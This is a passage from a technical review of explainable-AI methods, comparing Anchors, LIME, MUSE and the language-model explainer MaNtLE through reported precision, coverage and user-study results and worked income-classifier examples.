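Readers can tell when an anchor applies, but LIME has no such boundary, so the team simulated two kinds of LIME reader. One applied the weights to every test case, while the other made a prediction only when the linear formula gave a high enough probability. The team set that cutoff separately for each classifier so that the second reader's precision matched that of Anchors. The table gives average percentages.

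| Data and classifier | Precision: Anchors | Precision: LIME applied everywhere | Coverage: Anchors | Coverage: LIME with cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, logistic regression | 95.6 | 81.0 | 10.7 | 21.6 |
| Adult, boosted trees | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Adult, neural network | 95.6 | 79.6 | 7.6 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, logistic regression | 95.8 | 76.6 | 6.8 | 17.3 |
| Rearrest, boosted trees | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
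| Rearrest, neural network | 93.4 | 65.7 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Lending, logistic regression | 99.7 | 80.2 | 28.6 | 12.2 |
| Lending, boosted trees | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |
| Lending, neural network | 96.7 | 77.0 | 16.6 | 5.4 |

Anchors had a precision of 93% to 100%, compared with 66% to 81% for LIME applied to every case. Precision on held-out cases stayed near or above the 0.95 threshold, which confirms that the search works as designed. The comparison between explainers is uneven, because readers could use LIME to predict every case but could use an anchor for only 1% to 29% of them. For boosted trees on the Adult data, LIME gave the right label for 81% of all test cases, while a typical anchor gave the right label for roughly 9% and no label for nearly all the rest.

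The coverage columns are a fairer comparison, because precision is equal there. LIME covered more cases in five of the nine comparisons and Anchors in four. However, LIME's cutoff ranged from 67% to 91%, and the team had to look at the test answers to set it, which a real reader could not do. The advantage of Anchors is thus mainly that readers know which cases a rule covers, rather than that its rules cover more cases.

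Coverage also rises when a reader sees several anchors. Ten anchors chosen by submodular pick covered about half of the cases in one test. In *Nothing Else Matters*, two rules covered 65% of the Adult cases and 81% of the cases in a hospital dataset, which suggests that complex classifiers can behave simply on much of their data.

### The study of 26 students

The 2018 paper also reports a test with students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. Each student looked at ten predictions without explanations and then predicted the classifier's labels for ten new cases. They predicted ten more after seeing one explanation, and another ten after seeing a second. Students who saw LIME explanations for the Adult data saw Anchors explanations for the rearrest data, and vice versa. A shorter version of the test used a model that answers questions about pictures, with two pictures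 and one round of explanations for each.

The team told students to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident. Perceived coverage is therefore the share of cases they answered, and precision counts only those cases. Each cell gives the LIME result first, then the Anchors result.

| Task and number of explanations | Precision (%) | Perceived coverage (%) | Seconds per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
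| Adult, one | 68.3 / 100.0 | 89.2 / 43.1 | 28.5 / 13.0 |
| Adult, two | 89.9 / 87.4 | 78.5 / 62.3 | 37.8 / 10.5 |
| Rearrest, one | 98.1 / 97.8 | 55.4 / 24.6 | 24.6 / 14.4 |
| Rearrest, two | 72.9 / 95.8 | 63.1 / 45.4 | 24.4 / 19.2 |
| First picture, one | 57.5 / 93.0 | 71.5 / 31.9 | 8.6 / 5.4 |
| Second picture, one | 76.3 / 98.9 | 54.2 / 27.3 | 11.1 / 3.7 |

Students with anchors were faster in every row and much more precise in four of the six. In the other two, the tools were level on the rearrest data with one explanation, and LIME was slightly ahead on the Adult data with two (89.9% to 87.4%). With one LIME explanation for the first picture, students did worse than with no explanation (57.5% against 61.5%). A second anchor raised coverage on the Adult data but lowered precision from 100% to 87.4%, below the threshold the rules had to meet. Some students probably applied the rules to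 cases the rules did not cover.

The "I don't know" option favors narrow rules, because a reader who answers only the cases a rule covers will rarely be wrong. Multiplying precision by perceived coverage gives a rough estimate of the share of all cases that students got right, and LIME is ahead on this measure in every row. With one explanation on the Adult data, students got about 61% of all cases right with LIME and 43% with Anchors, compared with about 44% without explanations. However, they got about 28% of cases wrong with LIME and none wrong with Anchors. Anchors therefore suits readers for whom a wrong guess is worse than no guess. A later experiment removed this advantage by requiring an answer on every item.

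Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors and 24 thought anchors made them more precise. Many said applying a rule was easier than adding up weights, especially when they had more than one explanation.

### Rules that are too narrow or contradict each other

A rule may need so many conditions to reach high precision that it is almost useless for other cases. One person in the Adult data had a 57% predicted probability of earning more than $50,000, so almost any change to their details would have changed the prediction. Their anchor had nine conditions, including their age range, occupation, race and country. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME may be the better choice in such cases, because its weights show what pushes the prediction each way. *ReasonX* found that raising the precision Anchors required made its rules longer and reduced the number of cases they covered.

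A lower threshold can produce rules that contradict each other. In the income example, "education is HS, so low" has a precision of 0.8 if the hours come from the ten rows, and "hours are more than 50, so high" has a precision of 1. With $\tau$ at 0.8, both rules are anchors, and both apply to someone with a high-school education who works 60 hours. Raising $\tau$ to 0.95 removes the first rule and the conflict. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested the same remedy but expected conflicts to be unlikely.

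Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, found that conflicts between anchors are common. They repeated the 2018 setup with four classifiers on each of the three datasets, generated anchors for all the validation cases and used a logic solver to look for pairs of rules that give different labels to the same possible input. All 12 combinations of classifier and dataset had such pairs. The conflicting pairs made up between 0.25% and 9.38% of all pairs of rules with different labels, which on the Adult data meant at least 2,500 conflicts per classifier.

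The solver only had to find an input that could exist, so some of these conflicts may never affect a real person. Siala and colleagues also note that less accurate classifiers tended to have a higher percentage of conflicting pairs, but accuracy can't fully explain the differences. On the lending data, logistic regression had about the same test accuracy (83.5%) as the other three classifiers, but 9.38% of its pairs conflicted, compared with at most 2.47% for the others.

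### What the guarantee covers

An anchor is a rule meant to keep the prediction the same for most perturbations drawn from a chosen distribution. Several researchers have asked whether anchors also meet the stricter standard of logical sufficiency, which requires every possible input that satisfies the rule to get the same label. *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) was an early attempt to check this for both LIME and Anchors.

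*Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (Marques-Silva, 2023) reports such checks for boosted trees. On the Adult data, 80.5% of the anchors failed, compared with 99.4% on the rearrest data and only 3.0% on the lending data. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) found that at most 25% of the explanations from Anchors and a similar method were provably sufficient.

These figures show that readers should not take "enough" literally, but they do not show that the anchors fell short of their precision target. A rule with 95% precision has exceptions by design, and a single exception fails the logical test. The checks also treated every combination of feature values as possible, including ones that never occur in practice. Marques-Silva acknowledges this and says that later results were less negative on average once the checks accounted for which combinations are realistic.

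Other researchers have tried to give such rules a firmer guarantee. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) describes Anchors as combining a probabilistic standard with black-box access, "but only heuristically". *Learning Model Agnostic Explanations via Constraint Programming* (Koriche, Lagniez and colleagues, 2024) replaces the step-by-step search with a solver that looks for the best rule of limited length on a sample of the classifier's answers. For rules of up to five conditions on 60 yes-or-no features, its theorem requires about 4,800 answers to come within 0.1 of the lowest achievable error with 95% confidence. The bound holds on average over inputs, so the rule for any one person may be worse.

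The solver's rules had a lower error (one minus precision) than those from Anchors on each of 25 datasets. On one version of the Adult data, the error was 0.19 for the solver and 0.44 for Anchors. But the test put Anchors at a disadvantage in two ways. Koriche and colleagues split each numerical feature into three yes-or-no features and sampled all combinations equally, which produces people who belong to two age groups at once. They also report that Anchors sometimes gave a rule for a different label from the one the classifier had predicted. Such a rule is not an anchor by the 2018 definition, so part of the gap may come from the software or its setup. Anchors was much faster, taking less than a second, while the solver often used its full minute.

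In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other cases that the original prediction alone does not. They prove that an anchor with a precision below 1 is never informative if the classifier could be a decision tree of any depth. Given any finite list of new cases, a deep enough tree can put each one in its own tiny region, so it can give them any labels and still match the anchor's stated precision. Several such anchors are also uninformative if they do not overlap. An anchor is informative if its precision is exactly 1 or if the reader knows that the tree's depth is limited.

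This result concerns what readers can rule out with certainty. A rule with 95% precision still gives the right label for 95% of cases picked at random from those that meet it. Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic arguments to future work. Their theorem is therefore a stronger objection to relying on an anchor in a single legal dispute than to using one to predict many ordinary cases.

### An anchor and a group explanation

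An anchor can apply to thousands of people, but it differs from a group explanation because the search for it starts from one input. The input determines the label, and every condition in the rule must be true of that input. The anchor "education is MS and hours are more than 35, so high" covers three of the ten people in the income example. It gives no label for the other seven, three of whom also get "high".

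A group explanation has to account for a whole set of examples, usually with more than one label. The education rule, for example, covers all ten people but gives the wrong label for the person with a bachelor's degree who works 30 hours. An anchor for that person has to give the right label, because that is the input it explains. It might be "hours are 35 or fewer, so low", which covers only three people.

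Koriche and Bounia (2026), in *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, put a related distinction into mathematical form. For one input $x$, they measure the relevance of a set of features $K$ in the same way as an anchor's precision, as the probability that a random input with the same values for $K$ gets the same label. For the whole classifier, they average this over all inputs:

$$\mathbb{P}_{x\sim D,\ z\sim D(\cdot\mid z_K=x_K)}\left[f(x)=f(z)\right]$$

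The two measures can rank features differently. Suppose education and hours vary independently, with the frequencies in the ten rows. For the person with a master's degree who works 45 hours, education alone has a relevance of 0.7 and hours alone 0.6. Averaged over everyone, education scores 0.62 and hours 0.76, because very short or very long hours determine the label regardless of education. A summary of the classifier would therefore put hours first, even though an explanation of this prediction would start with education.

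The average is also easier to optimize. Finding the best small set of features for one prediction is intractable for neural networks in general. But Koriche and Bounia give an algorithm that finds a nearly optimal set for the whole classifier, using only queries to it, if the features vary independently. This set shows which features matter, but not which values lead to which label, so a reader could not use it to predict a new case.

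## MUSE: rule sets that describe how a classifier treats a group

Rule-based group explanations are older than MaNtLE. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues, 2017) presented BETA, which summarizes a classifier as a short set of if-then rules, sorted by the group they apply to. *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) developed BETA into MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations). In the 2019 paper's example, a doctor wants to know how a model that diagnoses depression treats patients who smoke or exercise, compared with those who don't. The practitioners interviewed in 2022 wanted the same kind of subgroup explanation.

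### Rules inside rules

A MUSE explanation has two levels: an outer condition picks out a group, and inner rules give the labels within it. For the fictional income classifier, it could be:

- If education is not HS:
  - if hours are more than 35, then high;
  - if hours are 35 or fewer, then low.
- If education is HS:
  - if hours are more than 50, then high;
  - if hours are 50 or fewer, then low.

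These rules match the classifier on all ten rows of the original table, while the simpler education rule matches eight.

The rules have no order, so a reader can apply one without checking the others first. If several rules apply to a person, MUSE uses the one that agrees with the classifier most often. If none apply, MUSE gives the classifier's most common label among the training rows that no rule covers.

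To build the rules, MUSE needs only a table of examples and the labels the classifier gave them. In the 2019 experiments, it collected combinations of feature values that occur in at least 1% of the rows and used them as candidate conditions. It then looks for the rule set $R$ with the best balance of agreement, clarity and length, which amounts to

$$\min_{R}\ \lambda_1\,\mathrm{conditions}(R)+\lambda_2\,\mathrm{shared}(R)+\lambda_3\,\mathrm{overlap}(R)-\lambda_4\,\mathrm{cover}(R)+\lambda_5\,\mathrm{disagree}(R)$$

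where

- $\mathrm{conditions}$ is the total number of conditions, counting an outer condition again for each of its inner rules;
- $\mathrm{shared}$ counts features that appear in both an outer condition and an inner rule;
- $\mathrm{overlap}$ counts the cases in which one row meets two rules;
- $\mathrm{cover}$ is the number of rows that meet at least one rule;
- $\mathrm{disagree}$ counts the cases in which a row meets a rule but has a different label from the classifier;
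- the $\lambda$s are weights that set how much each term matters.

There are also hard limits, which in the experiments were 20 rules, five groups and seven conditions in any outer or inner part.

Suppose we delete the two HS rules from the example. The remaining rules have four conditions instead of eight and cover six rows instead of ten. The HS rows now get the default label "low", which is wrong only for HS 55. Nothing else in the formula changes, so MUSE would keep the full set if $\lambda_4$ is larger than $\lambda_1$ and choose the shorter one if $\lambda_4$ is smaller.

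An exact search would take too long, so MUSE starts with the best single rule and keeps changing the set as long as the score improves noticeably. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that the result reaches at least about a fifth of the best possible score. This guarantee is weak because the score includes large constants that keep every term positive. With comparable weights, even an empty rule set, which has no conditions and never disagrees with the classifier, would reach that fraction.

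Users can also choose the features that define the groups. MUSE then allows only those features in the outer conditions, and the penalty on shared features makes it less likely to reuse them in the inner rules. An auditor who picked working hours in the income example might see the group "hours from 36 to 50", in which education determines the label.

### What the MUSE experiments measured

The main test used records of about 33,000 people and a neural network that diagnoses depression. The team compared MUSE with two other rule-based methods trained to imitate the network. Interpretable Decision Sets has unordered rules but no groups, and Bayesian Decision Lists has rules that must be read in order. With an average of ten conditions per rule, MUSE agreed with the network on about 80% of the records, while the other methods needed at least 20 to do as well. The BETA paper gives about 85%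 for the same comparison. It reports that BETA reached 85% with five groups, whereas LIME needed about 20 local formulas to match it.

These rules are still hard to read. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological research that people can typically keep track of only four or five interacting variables. The agreement figures are also hard to judge, because neither paper reports how often a baseline that always guesses the more common label would have agreed with the network.

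In a user study, 33 people each saw one rule set and answered five questions about it. For example, they had to say whether they could be certain that the model would label a 65-year-old woman healthy and, if not, what else would have to be true. Another 11 people answered the same questions using a version of MUSE whose groups used the features in each question.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
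|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 94.5% | 160.1 |
| Interpretable Decision Sets | 89.2% | 231.1 |
| Bayesian Decision Lists | 83.7% | 368.5 |
| MUSE, groups matched to the question | 98.3% | 78.3 |

The team marked the answers against the rule set, not the network. The study therefore shows that people can follow MUSE's rules, especially when the groups fit their question, but participants could have scored just as well with a rule set that misdescribed the network.

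This test did not include LIME. In early discussions, people found such questions almost impossible to answer with LIME because it does not specify which cases each formula applies to. The team instead asked 12 people which tool they would rather use for these questions, and all 12 chose MUSE.

### MUSE and LIME in a later comparison

Moradi and Samwald (2020), in *Post-hoc explanation of black-box classifiers using confident itemsets*, compared MUSE and LIME with their own method, CIE, which looks for combinations of feature values strongly associated with one class, even if they are rare. The table shows how often MUSE and LIME matched the classifier's predictions, averaged over three classifiers for each tabular dataset. For the single-prediction columns, Moradi and Samwald tested each explanation on the row it explains. For the class columns, they combined explanations into one summary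 per class. The LIME figures in the class columns are for the longest summaries they tried (10 features for tables and 50 words for texts).

| Dataset | MUSE, single predictions | LIME, single predictions | MUSE, whole class | LIME, whole class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 87.4% | 84.7% | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 86.6% | 82.0% | 82.9% | 81.1% |
| Thyroid disease | 81.9% | 88.3% | 80.0% | 83.7% |
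| Question topics (text) | 75.4% | 85.9% | 78.0% | 85.7% |
| Film reviews (text) | 72.2% | 84.0% | 77.3% | 84.1% |
| Spam messages (text) | 73.1% | 83.2% | 76.5% | 84.4% |

MUSE did better on two of the three tabular datasets, and LIME did better on all three text datasets. Moradi and Samwald attribute the text results to MUSE's reliance on common feature values, since common words rarely distinguish one class from another. LIME's advantage in the class summaries also depends on their length. With 10 or 20 words per class, LIME did worse than MUSE on all three text datasets, and it did better only with 30. Moradi and Samwald tested their own reimplementation of MUSE, which may not perform like the original.

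Twenty AI researchers and students also rated explanations of single predictions on a scale of 1 to 5. LIME averaged 2.83 and MUSE 1.74. The 12 people in the earlier survey were choosing a tool for questions about groups, so the two results do not conflict.

### Two features that always coincide

Even perfect agreement on labels cannot establish why a classifier makes its predictions. Suppose a different income classifier predicts "high" for everyone with an office job and "low" for everyone else. An explainer is given five graduates with office jobs and five non-graduates without them, and it produces the rule "if the person has a degree, then high, otherwise low". The rule matches all ten predictions, even though the classifier does not use education.

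| Degree | Office job | People among the ten | Classifier | Degree rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 5 | high | high |
| no | no | 5 | low | low |
| yes | no | 0 | low | high |
| no | yes | 0 | high | low |

The degree rule is right about all ten people but names a feature that the classifier ignores. If degrees and office jobs also coincide among the next thousand people, the rule will be right about all of them too, so a perfect score on those new examples would be no better evidence that the rule gives the classifier's reason.

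The rule fails when the two features vary separately. If we change only the degree of each of the ten people, the classifier's labels stay the same and the rule's labels all change, so the rule scores 0 of 10. If all four combinations are equally common, it scores 50%, no better than guessing. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani, 2020) gives a similar example, in which an explanation agrees perfectly with the classifier while two features are perfectly correlated but no longer does once they become independent. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2020) found that rules with high agreement can mislead users about which features matter.

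A black-box test can settle this case, unlike the earlier one in which two programs agree on every possible input. A single query about a graduate without an office job would reveal the degree rule.

### Explainers that can detect the difference

LIME and Anchors make such queries. For a graduate with an office job, removing the degree changes nothing and removing the job changes "high" to "low", so LIME would give the degree a weight of zero. Anchors would keep the degree and fill in the job from other rows. Only half of those perturbations would get "high", so "has a degree" would have a precision of 0.5, far below the usual threshold of 0.95. The rule "has an office job" would have a precision of 1.

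MUSE uses only observed rows, so it cannot make this distinction. A rule about degrees gets the same score as the same rule with office jobs in place of degrees, because the two have the same length, coverage and agreement. CIE and MaNtLE also use only observed rows.

Exact coincidence is rare, but any large dataset will be missing some combinations of feature values. With 20 yes-or-no features, 33,000 people can cover at most about 3% of the million possible combinations. Koriche and Bounia warn that an explanation fitted to such sparse data may miss interactions between features. They note that identifying the relevant features is notoriously hard from random examples alone, but tractable when one can choose which inputs to query.

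Lakkaraju, Arsov and Bastani tested how well explanations match a classifier when the population changes. They built explanations of neural networks from data on one state, school district or county, then measured the explanations' agreement with the networks on data from another. For LIME and SHAP, they used submodular pick to combine a few local formulas. Their tool, ROPE, chooses explanations that still agree with the classifier after small changes to a few features, which requires querying the classifier on altered inputs. The table shows agreement on the original population, then on the new one.

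| Method | Bail | High school graduation | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79%, then 64% | 68%, then 57% | 81%, then 69% |
| SHAP | 76%, then 66% | 67%, then 59% | 83%, then 68% |
| MUSE | 75%, then 59% | 66%, then 51% | 79%, then 61% |
| ROPE (a rule set for each subgroup) | 82%, then 77% | 73%, then 71% | 84%, then 78% |

MUSE lost the most agreement on every dataset, probably because it relies entirely on the original data. On the bail data, however, it lost only one percentage point more than LIME. ROPE is a closer comparison than LIME because it also produces rule sets. In a further test on the bail data, the classifier was itself a rule set, so its features were known. ROPE's rules shared about 16 features with the classifier, compared with about 12 for MUSE's.

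### Are altered inputs realistic?

Altering one feature at a time can produce people who could not exist. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) give the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. A classifier was not trained on such cases, so its outputs for them may reveal little about how it treats real people. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) argues that tools that shuffle features are misleading when the features are correlated and the model is flexible. Moradi and Samwald raise a similar objection to LIME and cite it as a reason to use only real records.

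Borgonovo and colleagues propose more realistic ways to alter cases. One of their methods predicts a feature from all the others and shuffles only what the prediction leaves unexplained. This keeps altered cases close to the data, but it cannot identify which feature the classifier uses in the ten-person example. Job and degree predict each other perfectly there, so nothing is left to shuffle and neither feature would seem to matter. Such scores measure only the information that a feature adds to the others. When a feature is shuffled freely, its effect is zero only if the model does not depend on it.

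The same choice arises with Shapley values, the basis of SHAP. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when that feature becomes known, taken over every order in which the features could become known. If "high" counts as 1 and "low" as 0, the expected output for someone unknown among the ten is 0.5. Suppose we then learn that the person has a degree. If we still let the job vary freely, the expected output stays at 0.5, so the degree gets a value of 0 and the job gets 0.5. If we instead look only at the graduates in the data, who all have office jobs, the expected output rises to 1, and each feature gets 0.25. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses a similar example to argue that values based on observed correlations can mislead. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) notes that the two calculations agree only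 if the features are independent.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice between varying features freely and following their observed correlations depends on the purpose. When they trained a model to predict who would die within five years without using body mass index, free variation gave body mass index no credit, while observed correlations gave it some. In a test on loan data, simulated applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average, and their predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from free variation. But observed correlations gave better results when the aim was to find which genes caused a simulated response to a drug. Free variation is therefore the better choice for explaining a classifier, provided that the altered cases are plausible, such as a graduate without an office job rather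 than a retired child.

The degree rule describes the ten people correctly, so it would still be useful to an auditor who wants to know who receives which prediction. In *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) call a set of rules "empirically adequate" if it agrees with every observation so far. They do not claim that such rules are the classifier's true reasoning, and they require the rules to be revised as soon as a new observation conflicts with them. By that standard, the degree rule is acceptable until the classifier is tested on a graduate without an office job and its prediction contradicts the rule.

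## MaNtLE: a language model that states a rule from ten predictions

Like MUSE, MaNtLE (Model-agnostic Natural Language Explainer) works from a table of examples and the labels a classifier gave them. But it uses a language model trained in advance, whereas MUSE searches for a new set of rules each time. Menon and colleagues trained the model on about 200,000 artificial tables with known rules so that it could write a likely rule from about ten rows of an unfamiliar table.

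### From ten rows to one sentence

A language model takes text as its input, so the first step is to write out each row in words. For the ten people in the income example, the input would begin roughly like this:

- example 1: education equal to HS. hours equal to 29. income equal to not high.
- example 2: education equal to HS. hours equal to 35. income equal to not high.

The last row is followed by the word "explanation" and a marker for missing text, which the model replaces with one sentence. It might write "If hours greater than 35, then it is usually high".

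The input uses "not high" rather than "low" because MaNtLE explains one label at a time and merges all the others. If a bank's classifier sorts applications into "approve", "refer" and "reject", an auditor can ask about "reject" against "not reject". Describing the whole classifier would take three sentences, one for each label.

MaNtLE is built on T5-Large, a mid-sized version of Google's T5, which learned from web text partly by filling in gaps. Menon and colleagues limit the input to 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), enough for 10 to 12 rows. If more rows are available, they draw eight groups of ten, generate explanations from each group, and keep the explanation that agrees best with all the rows.

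MaNtLE finds a pattern by contrasting two classes, so each class must make up at least 10% of the rows. With ten rows, one example of the rarer class meets this minimum, and a rule could fit all ten rows by using anything that sets that example apart.

### Training on artificial tasks

Nobody has thousands of real classifiers with correct explanations, so Menon and colleagues used a program that chose a rule and then made a table whose labels followed it. The method comes from *CLUES* (Menon, Ghosh and Srivastava, 2022), a benchmark for the reverse task, in which a program uses explanations to classify examples.

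Every artificial table has five features. The rules come in 24 types (2 × 3 × 4), with about 8,000 tasks of each type.

| Part of the rule | Options |
|---|---|
| Quantifier | none; one, such as "usually" |
| Conditions | one; two joined by "and" or "or"; a nested form such as "A and (B or C)" |
| Negation | none; in the condition ("hours not equal to 40"); in the label ("then not high"); in both |

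A quantifier determines how often the labels depart from the rule. For example, "usually" means that the labels follow the rule 70% of the time. In the *CLUES* procedure, a two-class task with the rule "if education is not HS, then usually high" gives "high" to about 70% of graduates but only about 30% of everyone else, because rows that do not meet the condition get the opposite label by default. The sentences that MaNtLE learned to write therefore leave half of the rule unstated. Someone who reads that graduates usually get "high" can't be sure from this that most people with a high-school education got the other label in the training tables.

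The program also replaced the feature names with random four-letter strings such as "hwyw", because in early experiments the model learned less well when the same name appeared in tasks with different rules. If more hours lead to "high" in one task and to "low" in another, the word "hours" doesn't help the model find the rule, and it has to use the values.

Random names should also make MaNtLE less likely to write what people expect, for instance that education leads to a high income. But when MaNtLE explains a real classifier, its input contains the real names (in lowercase and without spaces), and T5 may still associate them with what it learned from web text. Menon and colleagues do not report testing this, for example by swapping two feature names to see whether the explanation changes to match.

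Training took about 25 days on one graphics processor and used about eight million inputs, or roughly 40 for each task. MaNtLE needs no further training to explain a new classifier.

To test the effect of scale, Menon and colleagues ran smaller experiments on tasks whose rules combined conditions. Performance on 20 held-out tasks improved with model size, from T5-Small to T5-Large, and with the number of training tasks, from 1,000 to 50,000. T5-Large with 1,000 tasks did worse than T5-Small with 50,000, even though both trained for equally long, so the larger model did not make up for having fewer tasks. They lacked the computing power to try the two largest versions of T5. The experiments used only artificial tasks, so the gains may not carry over to real classifiers.

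### Choosing among candidate sentences

A language model can complete the same input in many ways, so Menon and colleagues tried three methods of choosing a sentence. Greedy decoding adds the most likely next word at each step. Beam search produces 20 likely sentences. A separate program then applies each one to the input rows and keeps the one that agrees with the most labels. But many of the 20 sentences used the same feature.

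PerFeat decoding forces more variety. For each feature, it starts a sentence with "If" and the feature's name, and the model finishes it. The program then chooses the best candidate in the same way. In the income example, the two candidates might be "If education not equal to HS, then it is usually high" and "If hours greater than 35, then it is usually high". If people who do not meet the condition count as low, the education sentence matches eight of the ten labels and the hours sentence matches nine, so PerFeat would keep the hours sentence.

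This choice favors lucky guesses, because the program tests the candidates on the same ten rows the model read. Suppose none of the five features is related to the label, and each candidate is right about half the time. A single candidate then agrees with five of the ten rows on average. The best of five independent candidates agrees with about 6.8, although it is no better than the others at predicting new cases.

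An experiment on the Adult census data fits this explanation. As Menon and colleagues raised the number of features from 5 to 11, PerFeat still agreed with the explained examples more often than greedy decoding did, but this advantage did not lead to better agreement on new examples.

Choosing a candidate also requires a program that can interpret each sentence and apply it to a row. Menon and colleagues released their code and trained model, but parts of the evaluation program work only for the Adult data, so anyone with a different dataset may have to adapt it.

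### What MaNtLE gets wrong

On artificial tasks, MaNtLE's sentence can be compared with the true rule. The examples below are condensed from tasks that Menon and colleagues kept out of training. The feature names are random strings, and some of the labels are invented words.

| True rule | MaNtLE's rule | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| pdsu ≤ 1014: no | pdsu not > 1020: certainly no | Different threshold, added quantifier |
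| bgbs ≠ 4: certainly 2 | bgbs = 4: seldom 2 | Same pattern, described from the other side |
| aehw = no and hxva = africas: tupa | hxva = africas: definitely tupa | Missing a required condition |
| kjwx ≥ 18 or bzjf > 1601: definitely 1 | kjwx not < 19: likely 1 | Missing an alternative condition |

The most serious problem is that MaNtLE seldom writes a rule with two conditions, and its agreement with the labels is lower on tasks that need such a rule. Leaving out a condition makes a rule too broad if the conditions are joined by "and", or too narrow if they are joined by "or". The fictional income classifier uses education and hours together, so any sentence about only one of them will be wrong for some people. For example, the sentence about hours is wrong for people without a degree who work between 36 and 50 hours.

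A different threshold is not always a mistake. Ten rows can only show that the label changes somewhere between two observed values. If no row has a pdsu value from 1015 to 1020, both versions of the first rule match the data equally well. Similarly, in the income example, one graduate works 30 hours and gets "low" and another works 36 and gets "high", so any cutoff from 30 to 35 hours fits the graduates' labels.

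Other numbers are plainly wrong. In a task to tell real banknotes from fake ones, MaNtLE wrote "If kurtosis lesser than 9600, then it is frequently Fake". Kurtosis here is a statistic computed from an image of the banknote. Another of MaNtLE's sentences for the same task used a threshold of 0.995, so a limit of 9,600 probably excludes no banknotes. The number may reflect the artificial training tables, since one published example has a column with values from 1,201 to 7,826. Menon and colleagues attribute such errors to hallucination (a language model's tendency to make things up) and to a poor understanding of numbers.

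MaNtLE also never wrote a sentence with a negated label, such as "then it is not high", although half of the 24 rule types allow one. It does worse on tasks with such rules. But it adds quantifiers to rules that have none, and it started doing this towards the end of training. This does little harm when the added word is "certainly", which stands for 95%.

The paper is inconsistent about nested rules. Its appendix includes them among the training types, but its limitations section suggests that MaNtLE may never produce them because the model is limited to the kinds of logic in its training data.

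### What the quantifiers stand for

Each quantifier in MaNtLE's sentences stands for a fixed probability that the label applies when a case meets the condition.

| Quantifiers | Probability |
|---|---|
| always, certainly, definitely | 95% |
| usually, normally, generally, likely, typically | 70% |
| often | 50% |
| sometimes, frequently | 30% |
| occasionally | 20% |
| rarely, seldom | 10% |
| never | 5% |

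Surprisingly, "frequently" stands for 30%, a lower probability than "often", so "frequently fake" means that 70% of the banknotes are real. The scale also has no word for probabilities between 70% and 95%, such as the 83% in the income example, where five of the six graduates get "high".

The values come from *Zero-shot Learning of Classifiers from Natural Language Quantification*, where Srivastava, Labutov and Mitchell (2018) chose them by intuition. They later compared the values with how crowd workers had used the words to describe sets of shapes. The values for "rarely" and "often" were roughly right, but the workers used "likely" for probabilities much higher than 70%, and "sometimes" for such a wide range that no single number would fit.

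However, even rough values can be useful. Srivastava and colleagues built a program that learned to classify shapes from people's descriptions alone. With these values, it was right 75.1% of the time. When they gave every quantifier the same value, its accuracy fell to 54.5%, barely above the 52.4% for random guessing.

Menon and colleagues checked whether MaNtLE chooses its quantifiers well. For classifiers trained on the Adult and travel insurance data, they took the cases that met the condition in each sentence and counted how often the classifier gave the stated label. Sentences with stronger quantifiers tended to hold more often. The rank correlation between the quantifiers' values and these frequencies was 0.78, where 1 would mean that both put the sentences in the same order.

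This does not show that the probabilities themselves are accurate. If rules with "certainly" held 70% of the time and rules with "usually" held 50% of the time, the words would be in the right order, but both would overstate how often the rules hold. It is also unclear whether the result applies to new cases, because the text describes a check on held-out examples while the plot's caption refers to the underlying input.

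The correlation also doesn't show that people understand the words as intended. Crowd workers in a pilot study had trouble interpreting them, so Menon and colleagues used percentages instead in their user studies.

### Compared with explanations written by people

*CLUES* includes 36 real classification tasks, called CLUES-Real. For most of them, crowd workers looked at 15 or 16 labeled rows and wrote at least two explanations of how to tell the classes apart. MaNtLE does much the same with ten rows, so Menon and colleagues compared its explanations with the human ones on three of these tasks.

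The reader in this test was a program called LaSQuE, which Ghosh, Menon and Srivastava (2022), in *LaSQuE*, designed to classify examples from explanations alone. A small language model scores how far a row supports an explanation ($s_e$), contradicts it ($s_c$) or does neither ($s_n$). If the explanation has a quantifier with value $p$ and the task has $|L|$ labels, the score for the label it mentions is proportional to

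$$p\,s_e+(1-p)\,s_c+\frac{s_n}{|L|}$$

For the other labels, $s_e$ and $s_c$ swap places. A matching row counts towards the label when $p$ is high and against it when $p$ is low. When $p$ is 0.5, the value for "often" in the table above, every label gets the same score, so the explanation has no effect. LaSQuE adjusts the values of $p$ during training and learns how much weight to give each explanation when it combines several.

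Menon and colleagues gave LaSQuE either ten explanations from MaNtLE or ten from people. The table shows the percentage of examples LaSQuE then classified correctly.

| Task | MaNtLE, greedy | MaNtLE, beam search | MaNtLE, PerFeat | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real or fake banknotes | 50.6 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 56.4 |
| Liver disease | 44.6 | 40.5 | 51.4 | 48.6 |
| Tic-tac-toe results | 63.0 | 56.8 | 57.8 | 66.1 |

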